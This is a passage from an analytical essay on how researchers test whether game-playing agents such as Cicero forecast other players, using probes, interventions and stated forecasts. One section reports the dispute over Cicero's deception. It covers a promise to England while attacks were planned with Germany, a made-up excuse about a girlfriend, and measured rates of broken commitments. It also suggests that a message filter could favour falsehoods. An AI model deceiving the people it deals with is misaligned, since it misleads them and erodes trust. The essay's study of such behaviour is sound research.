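Over 40 games, Cicero's two sets of orders produced 104 and 83 coordinated moves, a difference of about one every two games. Diplodocus-High offered the most support but had the fewest matches, so offering more support isn't enough to produce more matches. These averages have no error estimates, and the comparison favours the final orders for the reason given earlier.

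Cicero's orders changed during the conversations, but a message can change an order in two ways. It can alter the forecast of the other player, or it can alter Cicero's own anchor policy and so the small bonus for orders that fit the dialogue. Someone with the code and the conversations could separate these effects by recalculating each order twice, first with the final forecasts and the anchor policy from the start of the turn, then with the forecasts from the start of the turn and the final anchor policy.

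In the 24 games studied by Wongkamjan and colleagues, when people suggested a move to Cicero that wasn't in its first plan, the move appeared in its final orders 8.6% of the time. The study had no comparison group, so Cicero might have made some of those changes without the suggestion. A fair baseline would be how often Cicero adopts equally attractive moves that nobody suggested.

### How far the plan controls the message

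Cicero's forecasts can also affect its messages, because they help determine the intent that the dialogue model receives. In the expert ratings mentioned earlier, 117 of 126 messages written with intents (92.86%) were consistent with the plan, compared with 105 of 126 written without them (83.33%).

That second figure is high for a model that never received the plan. Its input included the board and the conversation, and a sensible message often fits a sensible plan by chance. A vague message fits almost any plan. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence that the plan shaped a message, and the intents can account for only the difference of 12 messages. If the two sets of ratings were independent, that difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error.

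The intents also seem to have improved the messages in other ways. Experts judged 37% of messages high quality with intents and 29% without. However, they rated unfiltered messages from interesting positions, so the results may not hold for the routine messages that make up most of a game.

As a second safeguard, the filter rejects drafts that contradict the plan. Its 65% recall was estimated from 20 contradictory messages among 1,013, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%.

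Contradictions are also so rare that most rejections are mistakes. Only one rejected draft in 19 contradicted the plan. The filter reduced the rate of contradictions from 2.0% of all drafts to 0.9% of those that passed. At that rate, the 5,277 messages that Cicero sent in the league would include nearly 50 that contradicted its plan when it sent them. This estimate is rough because the test messages came from an early version of Cicero and the other filters would have caught some of the contradictions.

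### Information that bypasses the forecast

Replacing a forecast or an intent is informative only if the next component cannot get the same information elsewhere. Research on *concept-bottleneck models*, which are classifiers built to be readable, shows how hard this is to guarantee. To identify a bird, for example, one network estimates features that people have named, such as wing colour, and a second network picks the species from those estimates alone.

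Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that such estimates contain information beyond the named features, an effect researchers call *leakage*. If the networks train together, the first can learn to output 0.83 for "red wings" when a red-winged bird has a long beak and 0.84 when it has a short one. A person reads both as "probably red", but the second network can use the difference to tell long beaks from short ones.

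Training may favour leakage because it can make a model more accurate. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) report in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage also makes the feature estimates less accurate, and that correcting one by hand no longer has the proper effect. They trace the problem partly to lists of features too short to determine the answer. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures of leakage and found that they strongly predict how a model behaves when someone overwrites its features.

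Overwriting a feature is the same operation as replacing a forecast. Suppose a designer adds a forecasting component to the single network from the Anna example and trains the whole system to win. When Anna is leaving, the component might learn to output 0.80 if she has no allies and 0.81 if she has a strong one. If an evaluator then enters 0.10 and the army stays put, the policy may be responding to an unfamiliar code rather than to a forecast that Anna will stay.

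Cicero's forecasts are less exposed to this problem. Its planner is a fixed calculation that treats the numbers as probabilities, and nobody trained the anchor policy to help Cicero win. Routes that bypass the forecasts are also easier to see in Cicero. A message can influence an order through Cicero's own anchor policy, which also helps choose the candidate orders the planner considers. To measure these effects, an evaluator can delete the message while holding the forecasts for the other players fixed. If Cicero's order changes, the message influenced it by a route other than those forecasts.

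The dialogue model has more ways to bypass the forecasts, because it receives the board and Cicero's conversations with all six other players as well as the intent. It could write to England based on something Germany said, regardless of the intent.

Leakage in the strict sense may also have affected the dialogue model's training. The annotation model was given each message when it predicted the orders used as the label, so those orders could reflect features of the message that have nothing to do with the plan. A hostile tone, for example, might change the predicted orders of units that the message never mentions. The dialogue model could have learned to rely on such correlations, which no longer hold in a game, where the orders come from planning. Nobody seems to have tested for this. An evaluator could change the orders of an unmentioned unit in the intent and see whether the tone of the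 message changes.

### Did Cicero plan to deceive?

There is also a dispute about whether Cicero's messages honestly reflect its plans. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) accuses it of premeditated deception. In the paper's main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the betrayal.

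Cicero's designers describe it as largely honest. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it bases each message on the action it intends to play that turn, and that it recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message. The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, acknowledged that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed, because it may change its plans, but denied that it intentionally lies to mislead opponents.

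The defence covers less than it may seem to, because Cicero plans only the current turn and fills in later turns by imitation. If the promise to England concerned a future invasion, Cicero had no calculated plan either to keep it or to break it.

In the league, a separate machine wrote to each player, so the one writing to England could have used a different plan from the one writing to Germany, and that plan could briefly have failed to reflect a new agreement with Germany. This might explain a contradiction within seconds of the agreement, but probably not one that lasted for several messages.

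The transcript shows what Cicero told each player, but not which plan produced each message. To settle the case, an evaluator would need the intent behind the promise to England, the intents behind the messages to Germany before and after it, and the plan held at that moment by the machine that chose Cicero's orders:

| What the logs contain when Cicero writes to England | What follows |
|---|---|
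| The intent behind the promise includes the attack | The message contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent |
| That intent excludes the attack, but the order machine plans it | The machines disagreed, and England received a false picture of Cicero's likely orders |
| Both exclude the attack, and it appears later | Cicero changed its plan |
| The promise concerns a later turn | The message came from imitation, and the current plan can't show whether it was honest |

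Even a contradiction wouldn't prove that Cicero chose the message to mislead, because the dialogue model sometimes departs from its intent by accident. Better evidence would come from the value-based filter, which scores some drafts by how well Cicero would do after the recipient's predicted response. The score doesn't depend on whether a draft is true. If the drafts it kept were false more often than those it rejected, the filter would be favouring deception even though nobody designed it to.

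Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. By this definition, changing a plan without telling an ally could count as deception if it happened regularly and helped Cicero win. The designers' defence concerns what Cicero planned when it wrote a message, so both sides can be right about the same message. The stronger charge of premeditation does depend on the plan, and the published messages don't establish what Cicero planned.

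Two of the other examples are easier to classify. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false regardless of what orders Cicero gave. The dialogue model had learned to imitate people, who give such excuses. In another game, Cicero played Austria, broke an agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. Because Cicero has a separate predictor, evaluators can test that excuse by checking whether its forecast for Russia on that turn gave an attack a high probability.

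### How often Cicero broke its word

A few striking transcripts can't show how common such cases are. Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for *broken commitments* in their 24 games. They used a program to translate messages into moves, then checked whether players ordered the moves they had committed to.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 53 of 6,960 | 0.8% |
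| Cicero to Cicero | 77 of 13,319 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 63 of 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 35 of 2,276 | 1.5% |

In a sample of 4,792 messages, the detector found 20 of the 28 that experts considered lies and wrongly flagged 19 others, so about half of the cases in the table may be false alarms. If the detector errs equally often for people and for Cicero, people still broke their word more often.

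The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew the program was playing, and suspicion of it may explain some of the difference. An agent that often changes its plans could also seem dishonest, even if each message matched its plan at the time.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, is harsher about Cicero's messages. USC Viterbi quotes him as saying, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." The low rate of broken commitments doesn't refute this, because the detector can judge only messages that contain a recognisable move. Annotators found no move in 4,412 of the 8,878 utterances from human games that they labelled to train the translation program.

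## Looking for anticipation in an agent with no separate predictor

An evaluator can overwrite a forecast only if the agent computes one. Cicero's value function outputs only expected scores. The function takes no messages as input, but Bakhtin and colleagues designed its training to reflect the private deals that players make.

Training began with a policy that imitated all players' orders jointly, so that it could learn which orders tend to go together in human games. A penalty then kept self-play close to this policy, and the value function learned to predict the scores from such play.

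Suppose France and Germany can take a province from Cicero if one attacks and the other supports, and each chooses either role half the time. They will succeed half the time if they choose independently, and every time if they coordinate. If losing the province lowers Cicero's score by 0.04, the threat lowers the position's value by 0.02 when the neighbours act independently and by 0.04 when they coordinate. A value function trained on coordinated play will therefore rate such positions lower than one trained on independent play, making Cicero more likely to avoid them. The anticipation is implicit because the value function outputs no forecast of what France or Germany will do.

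An evaluator can't recover a forecast from the value either. A reduction of 0.04 could reflect a certain loss of 0.04 or a 50% chance of losing 0.08.

### Changing how the value function learned

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four value functions in two settings and reported these average scores, with errors of about one point:

| Training of the value function | Against six coordinating programs | Among programs that choose independently |
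|---|---|---|
| Imitation, players modelled separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, players modelled jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Older self-play method, players modelled separately | 47% | 26% |
| Cicero's self-play method, players modelled jointly | 55% | 22% |

Cicero's method beat the older self-play method by 8 points when the opponents coordinated and trailed it by 4 when they didn't. If the reported errors are standard errors, the differences are about 6 and 2.7 standard errors. A general improvement in play would have raised both scores, so the reversal suggests that the value function's estimates depend on how much coordination there was in its training.

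Part of the 8 points may come from another difference between the two self-play methods, which is how they keep play close to human play. The two imitation methods are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the simulated players choose their orders jointly. Joint choice gained 1 point against coordinating opponents and lost 2 points among independent ones, and sampling error could explain either difference. So learning from coordinated play may help only when combined with self-play, or much of Cicero's lead may come from something else in its method.

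The six coordinating opponents were programs that imitate human orders, all controlled by one joint policy. Cicero's self-play stayed close to the same kind of policy, so these opponents probably resembled its training partners. The scores don't measure how well the value function works in games with people.

Without the messages, the value function also can't respond to a particular agreement. It has learned only what usually happens in such positions, including positions where two neighbours have recently helped each other.

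### Choosing a forecast to look for

Meta could make this comparison because it had trained several versions of one component. An evaluator of a finished end-to-end policy usually has only one version and has to examine its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and action. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from those activations.

The evaluator should decide which quantity to look for before training the probe. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban has no other player to predict, so the study is a precedent only for the method. The researchers wanted to know whether the network plans ahead, although its designers gave it no model of the game. They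 reasoned that a plan would have to specify, for every square, from which direction the player will next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. They took the correct answers for the probe from what the network went on to do.

For the single network that attacks Anna's garrison, the obvious quantity is whether the garrison will leave this turn. The evaluator records the network's activations $h$ before anyone reveals their orders, labels each turn with what Anna then ordered, and fits

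$$p(\text{leaves}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are all that the probe learns. The test games should involve different people from the games used to fit the probe, as in the scoring of Cicero's forecasts.

The resulting probability is the probe's forecast, not the network's, even if the probe works well. Suppose some internal quantity makes the network attack as if Anna left 90% of the time, in positions where she leaves 60% of the time. A probe trained on Anna's real orders will output about 60%, because its training corrects the network's error. Log loss and calibration would then measure the probe's accuracy rather than the network's. Cicero's forecasts don't have this problem, because the program itself computes the probabilities.

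### Ruling out simpler explanations for the probe's score

A large probe may compute Anna's retreats itself, using the activations only as a description of the board. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. Here, the evaluator could give every province a permanent random label, "leaves" or "stays", and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with play, so the probe can only memorise them. If it gets 88% of the random labels right and 90% of Anna's real moves, the 90% is poor evidence that the network itself predicts her moves. Bush and colleagues kept this risk low by using probes with as few as 160 parameters.

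Even a small probe may succeed because the answer was already easy to read from the input. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can make information about Anna easier to use but can't add to it. The evaluator therefore needs a second predictor, trained on the raw input, for comparison.

Comparing a probe on the agent's activations with one on its raw input can understate how much can be predicted from the input. Suppose Anna tends to retreat when her garrison is surrounded and the province behind it is free. A linear classifier may miss this combination in the raw input, while a slightly more flexible one finds it easily. In the Sokoban study, the main comparison gave the input probe a single square or a patch of nine, whereas the network's activations for a square can combine information from across the board. It isn't surprising that the activations predicted the network's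 future moves far better.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a predictor reaches from a simple part of the input, which the evaluator has chosen in advance. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

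Suppose a probe predicts Anna's retreats with 84% accuracy. If a baseline that uses only the season and the number of enemy units next to the garrison reaches 78%, and a strong predictor with the full input reaches 90%, then $U = 0.5$. If that baseline reaches 84% instead, the probe's score is no evidence that the network has inferred anything about Anna.

The choice of floor determines what a high score means. A floor based on the board tests whether the network uses anything beyond the board, while a floor that also includes keywords from Anna's messages tests whether it does more than react to those keywords. Garg recommends a series of floors when no single one is the obvious choice.

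The ceiling matters when an evaluator tests new people. Garg trained small networks to combine results from simulated scientific studies that differed from each other to an unknown degree, then probed them for a quantity that depended on those differences. On noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the gap on the original data and 82% on the noisier data, so its lower score didn't show that the networks' internal representation had got worse. Likewise, a probe for Anna's retreats may score lower on strangers because strangers are harder to predict, even if the network models them just as well.

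### Networks that learn to represent their partners

Researchers have probed agents for models of other players since at least 2018, when Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding (*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*). They used a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark each of the others would end up covering. With the original training method, the probe's accuracy was suspiciously high because the agents had come to favour particular landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three, so the probe could guess landmark 3 every time.

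Matiisen and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the agents between episodes. The probe then predicted the other agents' landmarks from the network's first layer with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It also outperformed a linear probe on the raw input. Predictions from the second layer, which is closer to the action output, were worse. The researchers found information about other agents' goals in a usable form, but they didn't change the activations to test whether the agents used it.

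In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a memory to play the cooking game Overcooked with programmed partners. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving soup, and others were the reverse. The agent had to find out what its partner was good at, and it could tell the partner which job to do. Training rewarded the agent only for delivering soup, not for identifying its partner.

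The researchers recorded the agent's memory while it played with 46 different partners in five kitchens, and trained linear probes to recover the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. They did best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much worse on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs. This suggests that agents learn more about a partner when the information can affect their own choices.

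The probes were tested on new episodes but with the same partners they had been trained on, so they may have learned to recognise individual partners instead of detecting speed in general. Random numbers are also a very weak baseline. A better baseline would be a count of how often the partner had acted so far, which might reveal the partner's speed without using the agent's memory.

A third group of agents gives a direct reason not to assume that an agent uses all the information probes can read from its memory. These agents had trained with one unchanging partner, so their training didn't require them to learn how partners differ. The probes could still recover other partners' speeds from their memory, and did so better than with the agents that couldn't assign jobs. A partner's speed affects what happens in the kitchen, so a network that remembers recent events will carry traces of that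 speed whether or not they affect its decisions.

The same problem would arise inside Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an architecture in which the value function can share a network with the dialogue-free policy. A probe of the shared network would probably find Germany's coming support for France, because the policy needs that information to predict orders, but the value function might not use it.

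The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they use the stored speed. When Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one whose strengths were reversed, the agents switched their partners to the other job and soup production recovered. But an agent could achieve this with a simple rule, such as changing the partner's job whenever soup arrives too slowly. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could alter the stored speed before the kitchen slows down. An agent that relies on it should reassign the partner straight away. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, but they suggest a related experiment in which an agent starts an episode with the memory of an earlier one with the same partner.

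### Changing what the network represents

An *activation intervention* changes a network's internal numbers while leaving its input alone. With the probe for Anna's garrison, the smallest change that makes the probe output a chosen probability $p^*$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - (w \cdot h + b)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Substituting $h'$ into the probe's formula returns $p^*$. The network then continues its calculation from $h'$, and the evaluator records whether its move changes.

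Bush and colleagues used a simpler version that adds the probe's weights to the activations. They designed 50 puzzles with a short and a long route, 25 in which the player follows the route and 25 in which it pushes a box along it. They reflected and rotated these to make 200 levels of each type. The network normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only when the network solved the level by the long route.

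As a control, they repeated this with randomly generated probes, scaled so that the changes were about as large. The table gives the success rates:

| Layer changed | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

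The trained probes did much better than the random ones in every layer, which is strong evidence that the network's plan affects its moves. But on the player's route in layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded on over 60% of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the network avoid it. An evaluator who tried one trained probe and no random ones could easily mistake such a disturbance for a change of plan.

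Bush and colleagues found other signs of planning. When they made the network wait for five steps at the start of a level, the plan their probes recovered predicted its later moves more accurately. During training, the probes also became able to recover the plan at about the time the network began to solve more levels when given extra time. These findings support the intervention results, but they are correlations.

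#### Separating a forecast of Anna from a plan to attack

The Sokoban study looked for the network's own future moves. When an evaluator looks for a forecast of someone else's move, the network's own plan becomes a confounder. If the network usually attacks when Anna is about to leave, a probe trained to detect that Anna will leave may instead detect the network's plan to attack. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe found would then make the network attack, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the push had changed the network's forecast of Anna's move.

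The evaluator can avoid this with positions where the same forecast calls for different moves. Suppose the intervention raises the probe's reading from 0.3 to 0.7:

| Position | Expected move if the change affects a forecast of Anna | Expected move if it affects a plan to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking pays if Anna leaves with probability above 0.5 | Attack | Attack |
| A failed attack would be so costly that it pays only above 0.9 | Hold | Attack |
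| The garrison can leave only by marching on the network's undefended home | Go back and defend | Attack |

The last two positions are the most informative. The thresholds are the evaluator's estimates, and the network may value positions differently, so the test needs many positions of each type. It also needs, as controls, random changes of the same size and, ideally, changes along the direction for an unrelated quantity.

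Nobody seems to have published such a test on a Diplomacy agent's hidden expectations of a person.

### Beliefs and users in language models

Language models provide more examples, because many have public weights and researchers can test them on stories written so that each character's beliefs are known. In a typical false-belief story, Mara puts her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to a bag while she is out. The reader knows the keys are in the bag, but Mara still believes they are in the drawer.

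*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) probed two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for both the reader's belief and the character's. It trained separate probes on the attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between words. Some heads carried both beliefs, though the models generally favoured the reader's. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones, so a linear probe alone would have underestimated how much information the heads carried.

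According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researchers also steered the models' activations along the probes' directions, which changed how well the models answered theory-of-mind questions, including questions from tasks that the probes hadn't trained on. The effect on those other tasks makes it less likely that the probes had merely picked up the wording of one kind of story. The review reports that the representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable, while the representations of other people's beliefs shift with changes in the prompt that shouldn't matter.

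Steering could change the number of correct answers just by making a model generally better or worse at such questions. A more specific test would steer the representation of Mara's belief towards "bag" and then ask where Mara will look and where the keys are. The model should answer that Mara will look in the bag, and its answer about the keys' location shouldn't change. If both answers change whenever the evaluator steers either belief, the intervention hasn't isolated Mara's point of view.

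*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies similar methods to a model that watches videos. It trains a probe for every attention head, selects the most accurate heads and intervenes along their probes' directions. The probes could read the character's belief accurately from many heads. But the scenes were set in a simple two-dimensional grid world, and the paper suggests that this simplicity made it easy for the beliefs to reach the model's final layers.

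#### Models of the user

A chatbot's user resembles a human Diplomacy player more than a story character does. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. This looks like strong evidence of a hidden user model.

Garg trained a classifier on the text of the same conversations, using only counts of short word and letter sequences. Its accuracy was 92% to 98%, and every published accuracy lay within its margin of error. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so a user's age could be obvious from the words alone. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

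When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Changing the source of the text lowers this baseline and leaves more room for a probe to improve on it. For a Diplomacy agent, the evaluator could fit a probe on turns where players announce their retreats and test it on turns where they retreat without announcing it.

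*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) studies 13 user attributes in three newer open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. It compresses each model's information about a user into a single vector, and a probe can read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full activations. To steer a model from one attribute to another, the researchers subtract the average vector for users with the old attribute from the average for users with the new one. They test random directions at the same range of strengths as the user vector. This makes the comparison fairer, because a tuned intervention could beat an untuned random one through tuning alone.

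Representing a user's attributes is also different from predicting what the user will do. A model may represent that a user is a teenager, and even change its tone to suit, without any expectation of the user's next action. To test the claim that an agent predicts people, a probe should target the person's next action, or at least a plan from which that action follows.

### The objection that probes find what evaluators look for

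Evaluators choose the quantity, the labels and the layer, and often try many combinations, so by chance alone they might find what looks like a model of Anna in almost any network. Mistral-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them carried any information about a yes-or-no question and their errors were independent, the best head on a test of 200 stories would still score about 61%. Evaluators can remove this advantage by choosing the head on one set of stories and testing it on another.

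An evaluator may also impose human categories on a network that works differently. Garg's analysis of Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, shows how much this matters. Researchers first tried to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe got 74% right, worse than the 80% reached by a predictor that used who had placed each disc but didn't work out which discs had since been flipped. When later researchers tested instead for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy. The network had represented the board all along, but relative to the player whose turn it was.

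This example shows that a probe's success depends on the question. It also shows that a probe doesn't succeed with every reasonable question, since the probe here failed to find black and white.

Interventions answer more of the objection, because the evaluator's labels play no part in the network's original training. If the evaluator had invented the category, we would not expect a push along the category's direction to produce the predicted detour in 98.8% of Sokoban levels. The evidence is weaker for the box's route in layer 1, where the success rate was 56.2%, against 31.5% for random changes. Interventions are also more convincing when the predicted behaviour is unusual. Many disturbances could cause the network to attack, but a return to defend its home would be much harder to produce by accident.

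An intervention can still create an effect that doesn't occur in normal play. A large push may move the activations far outside their usual range, where an otherwise unimportant direction starts to affect the output. The evaluator should therefore compare the size of the push with the usual difference in activations between turns when Anna leaves and turns when she stays. The evaluator can also copy the activations from a turn when she was clearly about to leave into a similar turn when she wasn't. Both sets of activations come from real positions, although the combination may not occur in normal play.

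### What a positive result leaves uncertain

If the probe for Anna's garrison beats a strong baseline on new players, and interventions make the network attack, hold or defend as predicted, then the network very probably contains something that works like a forecast. The forecast's accuracy remains unclear, because the probe's training would have corrected any constant bias in the forecast.

The evaluator could estimate the bias from the network's choices. If the network attacks whenever the probe reads above 0.4, in positions where the gains and losses justify attacking only above 0.6, it may overestimate the chance of a retreat. It may instead favor attacking, and the evaluator can't tell which from its choices alone.

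The hidden forecast could still rest on the wrong evidence, following friendly phrases just as Cicero's anchor policy did. The probe makes this easier to check, because the evaluator can run paired-input tests on the probe's output as well as on the network's moves. But changing a message may also change other activations that the probe relies on, so its output could shift even if what the network acts on stays the same.

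The interventions also don't show how often the forecast matters in ordinary games, because the evaluator chose positions where it should tip the balance.

### What a negative result leaves uncertain

If the probe does no better than the floor, the evaluator may have probed for the wrong feature, as with black and white in Othello. The forecast might be in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Or the floor may be so close to the ceiling that the probe had no room to improve on it.

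A failed intervention also supports only a limited conclusion. If none of 200 interventions changes the network's move, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the intervention would change the move in less than about 1.5% of similar positions. But this bound applies only to the direction and layer tested. The network could store a second copy of the same information elsewhere and use that copy to choose its move.

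An agent may also lack a partner model because it doesn't need one. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that when they made their Overcooked agent much faster, it settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on its partner's abilities. Testing that agent in a kitchen where it can do everything itself would reveal little about what the same architecture could learn elsewhere.

Anticipation is hardest to detect when an agent's behaviour fits that of other players in the same way every episode. Before Matiisen and colleagues introduced the shuffling, agent 3 nearly always went to landmark 3, and its partners left that landmark free. Agent 3's behaviour depended on what the others would do, but a probe could not detect this expectation because probes can read only quantities that vary, and it was the same in every episode.

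Matiisen and colleagues showed the dependence by replacing the other two agents with programs that always went to fixed landmarks. When the programs left landmark 3 free, the group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. The success rate fell to 5% when they left landmark 1 free and to 2% when they left landmark 2 free.

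## Asking a language-model agent to state its forecast

Probing requires access to a network's activations. When the agent is a language model, an evaluator can also ask it what the others will do. A *stated forecast* is a prediction of others' actions that a language-model agent writes out before it acts. Many current agents produce one every turn because their designers prompt a single model to predict and then choose an action.

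Suppose the single network in the Anna example is a model of this kind. It writes that Anna's garrison will leave with probability 80%, then attacks. An evaluator can score the 80% against what Anna does, just as with Cicero's forecasts. But Cicero passes its forecasts to a fixed calculation that picks the order, whereas nothing in this network's design forces its move to depend on its forecast. The network reads the forecast back, along with the board and all of Anna's messages, and writes a move. The forecast may be the reason for the attack. Or the network may already have been likely to attack and written a forecast to match, or the forecast may have had no effect on the move.

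### How the forecast enters the decision

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a typical two-stage agent. One module predicts the partner's next action, and another uses that prediction and a description of the situation to choose the agent's action.

The right prediction depends on how much the partner is thinking about the agent. When two people meet at a narrow door, someone who ignores the other person walks straight through, and someone who expects the other to do that waits. If both wait, nobody gets through. The agent therefore simulates partners who reason to different depths, compares their actions with the real partner's, and relies on the simulated partner that has matched best so far.

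Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that tests written hypotheses about other players, such as "this player always picks rock". The language model predicts the player's next choice under each hypothesis. A correct prediction earns $r = 1$ and a wrong one $r = -1$, and the hypothesis's value $V$ changes by the rule

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V).$$

The agent relies on a hypothesis once $V$ passes 0.7. If $V$ starts at zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then cuts it to 0.23. A single error would lower even a value of 1 to 0.4, so the agent quickly stops relying on a hypothesis when a player changes strategy, but also when a player makes one odd move.

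In this agent, ordinary code selects which hypothesis to rely on, so it is more like Cicero than an agent that only follows a prompt. But the language model that writes the plan also receives a record of earlier play, and could plan from that record without using the hypothesis.

The researchers tested the effect of the checking step in a version of rock, paper, scissors where players collect resources before they meet. GPT-4 found the right hypothesis only some of the time without the step. Adding it improved the agent's performance, and the agent averaged a reward above 10 against every type of opponent. Letting the model refine its best earlier hypotheses helped most against a difficult bot that always plays the best reply to the agent's previous choice.

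The weaker version still wrote hypotheses, so this ablation measures the value of checking predictions, not of making them. The full agent calls the language model up to eight times per update while it has no trusted hypothesis. This extra computation might explain some of the improvement, although Cross and colleagues found that the episodes that used the most computation tended to go worse, because a good hypothesis soon reduces the number of calls.

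The agent's rewards also rose sharply around the time it began to trust a hypothesis. Using the hypothesis could explain the rise, but so could having seen more of its opponent by then. Swapping the trusted hypothesis for a false one would distinguish between these explanations.

All the other players in these tests were bots. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, a reinforcement-learning agent that writes no hypotheses got the best overall result. Cross and colleagues point out that an agent can do well there by following a fixed rule, such as copying its partner's last choice, without working out what kind of partner it faces.

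### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* provides a much larger set of stated forecasts. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne showed the models a description of each option but not the points he assigned it for scoring.

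Before choosing an action, a model wrote an assessment of its opponent, including whether the opponent's announcements matched its actions and whether it carried out its threats. The model next named the option it expected the opponent to choose, rated its confidence as high, medium or low, and gave its reasons. It then announced an intention, which could be false, and chose an action. The prompt for the action repeated the assessment and the forecast word for word, and the model had to explain how its action related to its forecast.

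This produced about 650 forecasts. Besides the average misses mentioned earlier, Payne reports how often the forecasts came close and how often they badly underestimated the opponent:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low | Average direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 190 | 66% | 6% | 6 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | About 280 | 59% | 11% | 43 points too low |
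| Gemini | About 180 | 51% | 8% | 55 points too high |

Payne counts a forecast within 50 points as exact, but the options are unevenly spaced. A forecast of border clashes (60 points) counts as exact even if the actual choice is limited sanctions (20) or all-out conventional war (100). Among the nuclear options, a forecast that is off by one step usually misses by 100 points or more. The share of forecasts that named the right option would be easier to interpret.

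The paper also doesn't compare the forecasts with a baseline. Always predicting that the opponent would repeat its last action might have done well, especially when GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne has published the full results, so anyone could calculate that baseline without running a model.

The ranking of the forecasters is also not quite fair, because Gemini may have had the harder opponent to predict. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline, where its average action was 200 points, compared with 78 in games without one. Gemini faced it in five games with a deadline and one without, while Claude faced it in three of each.

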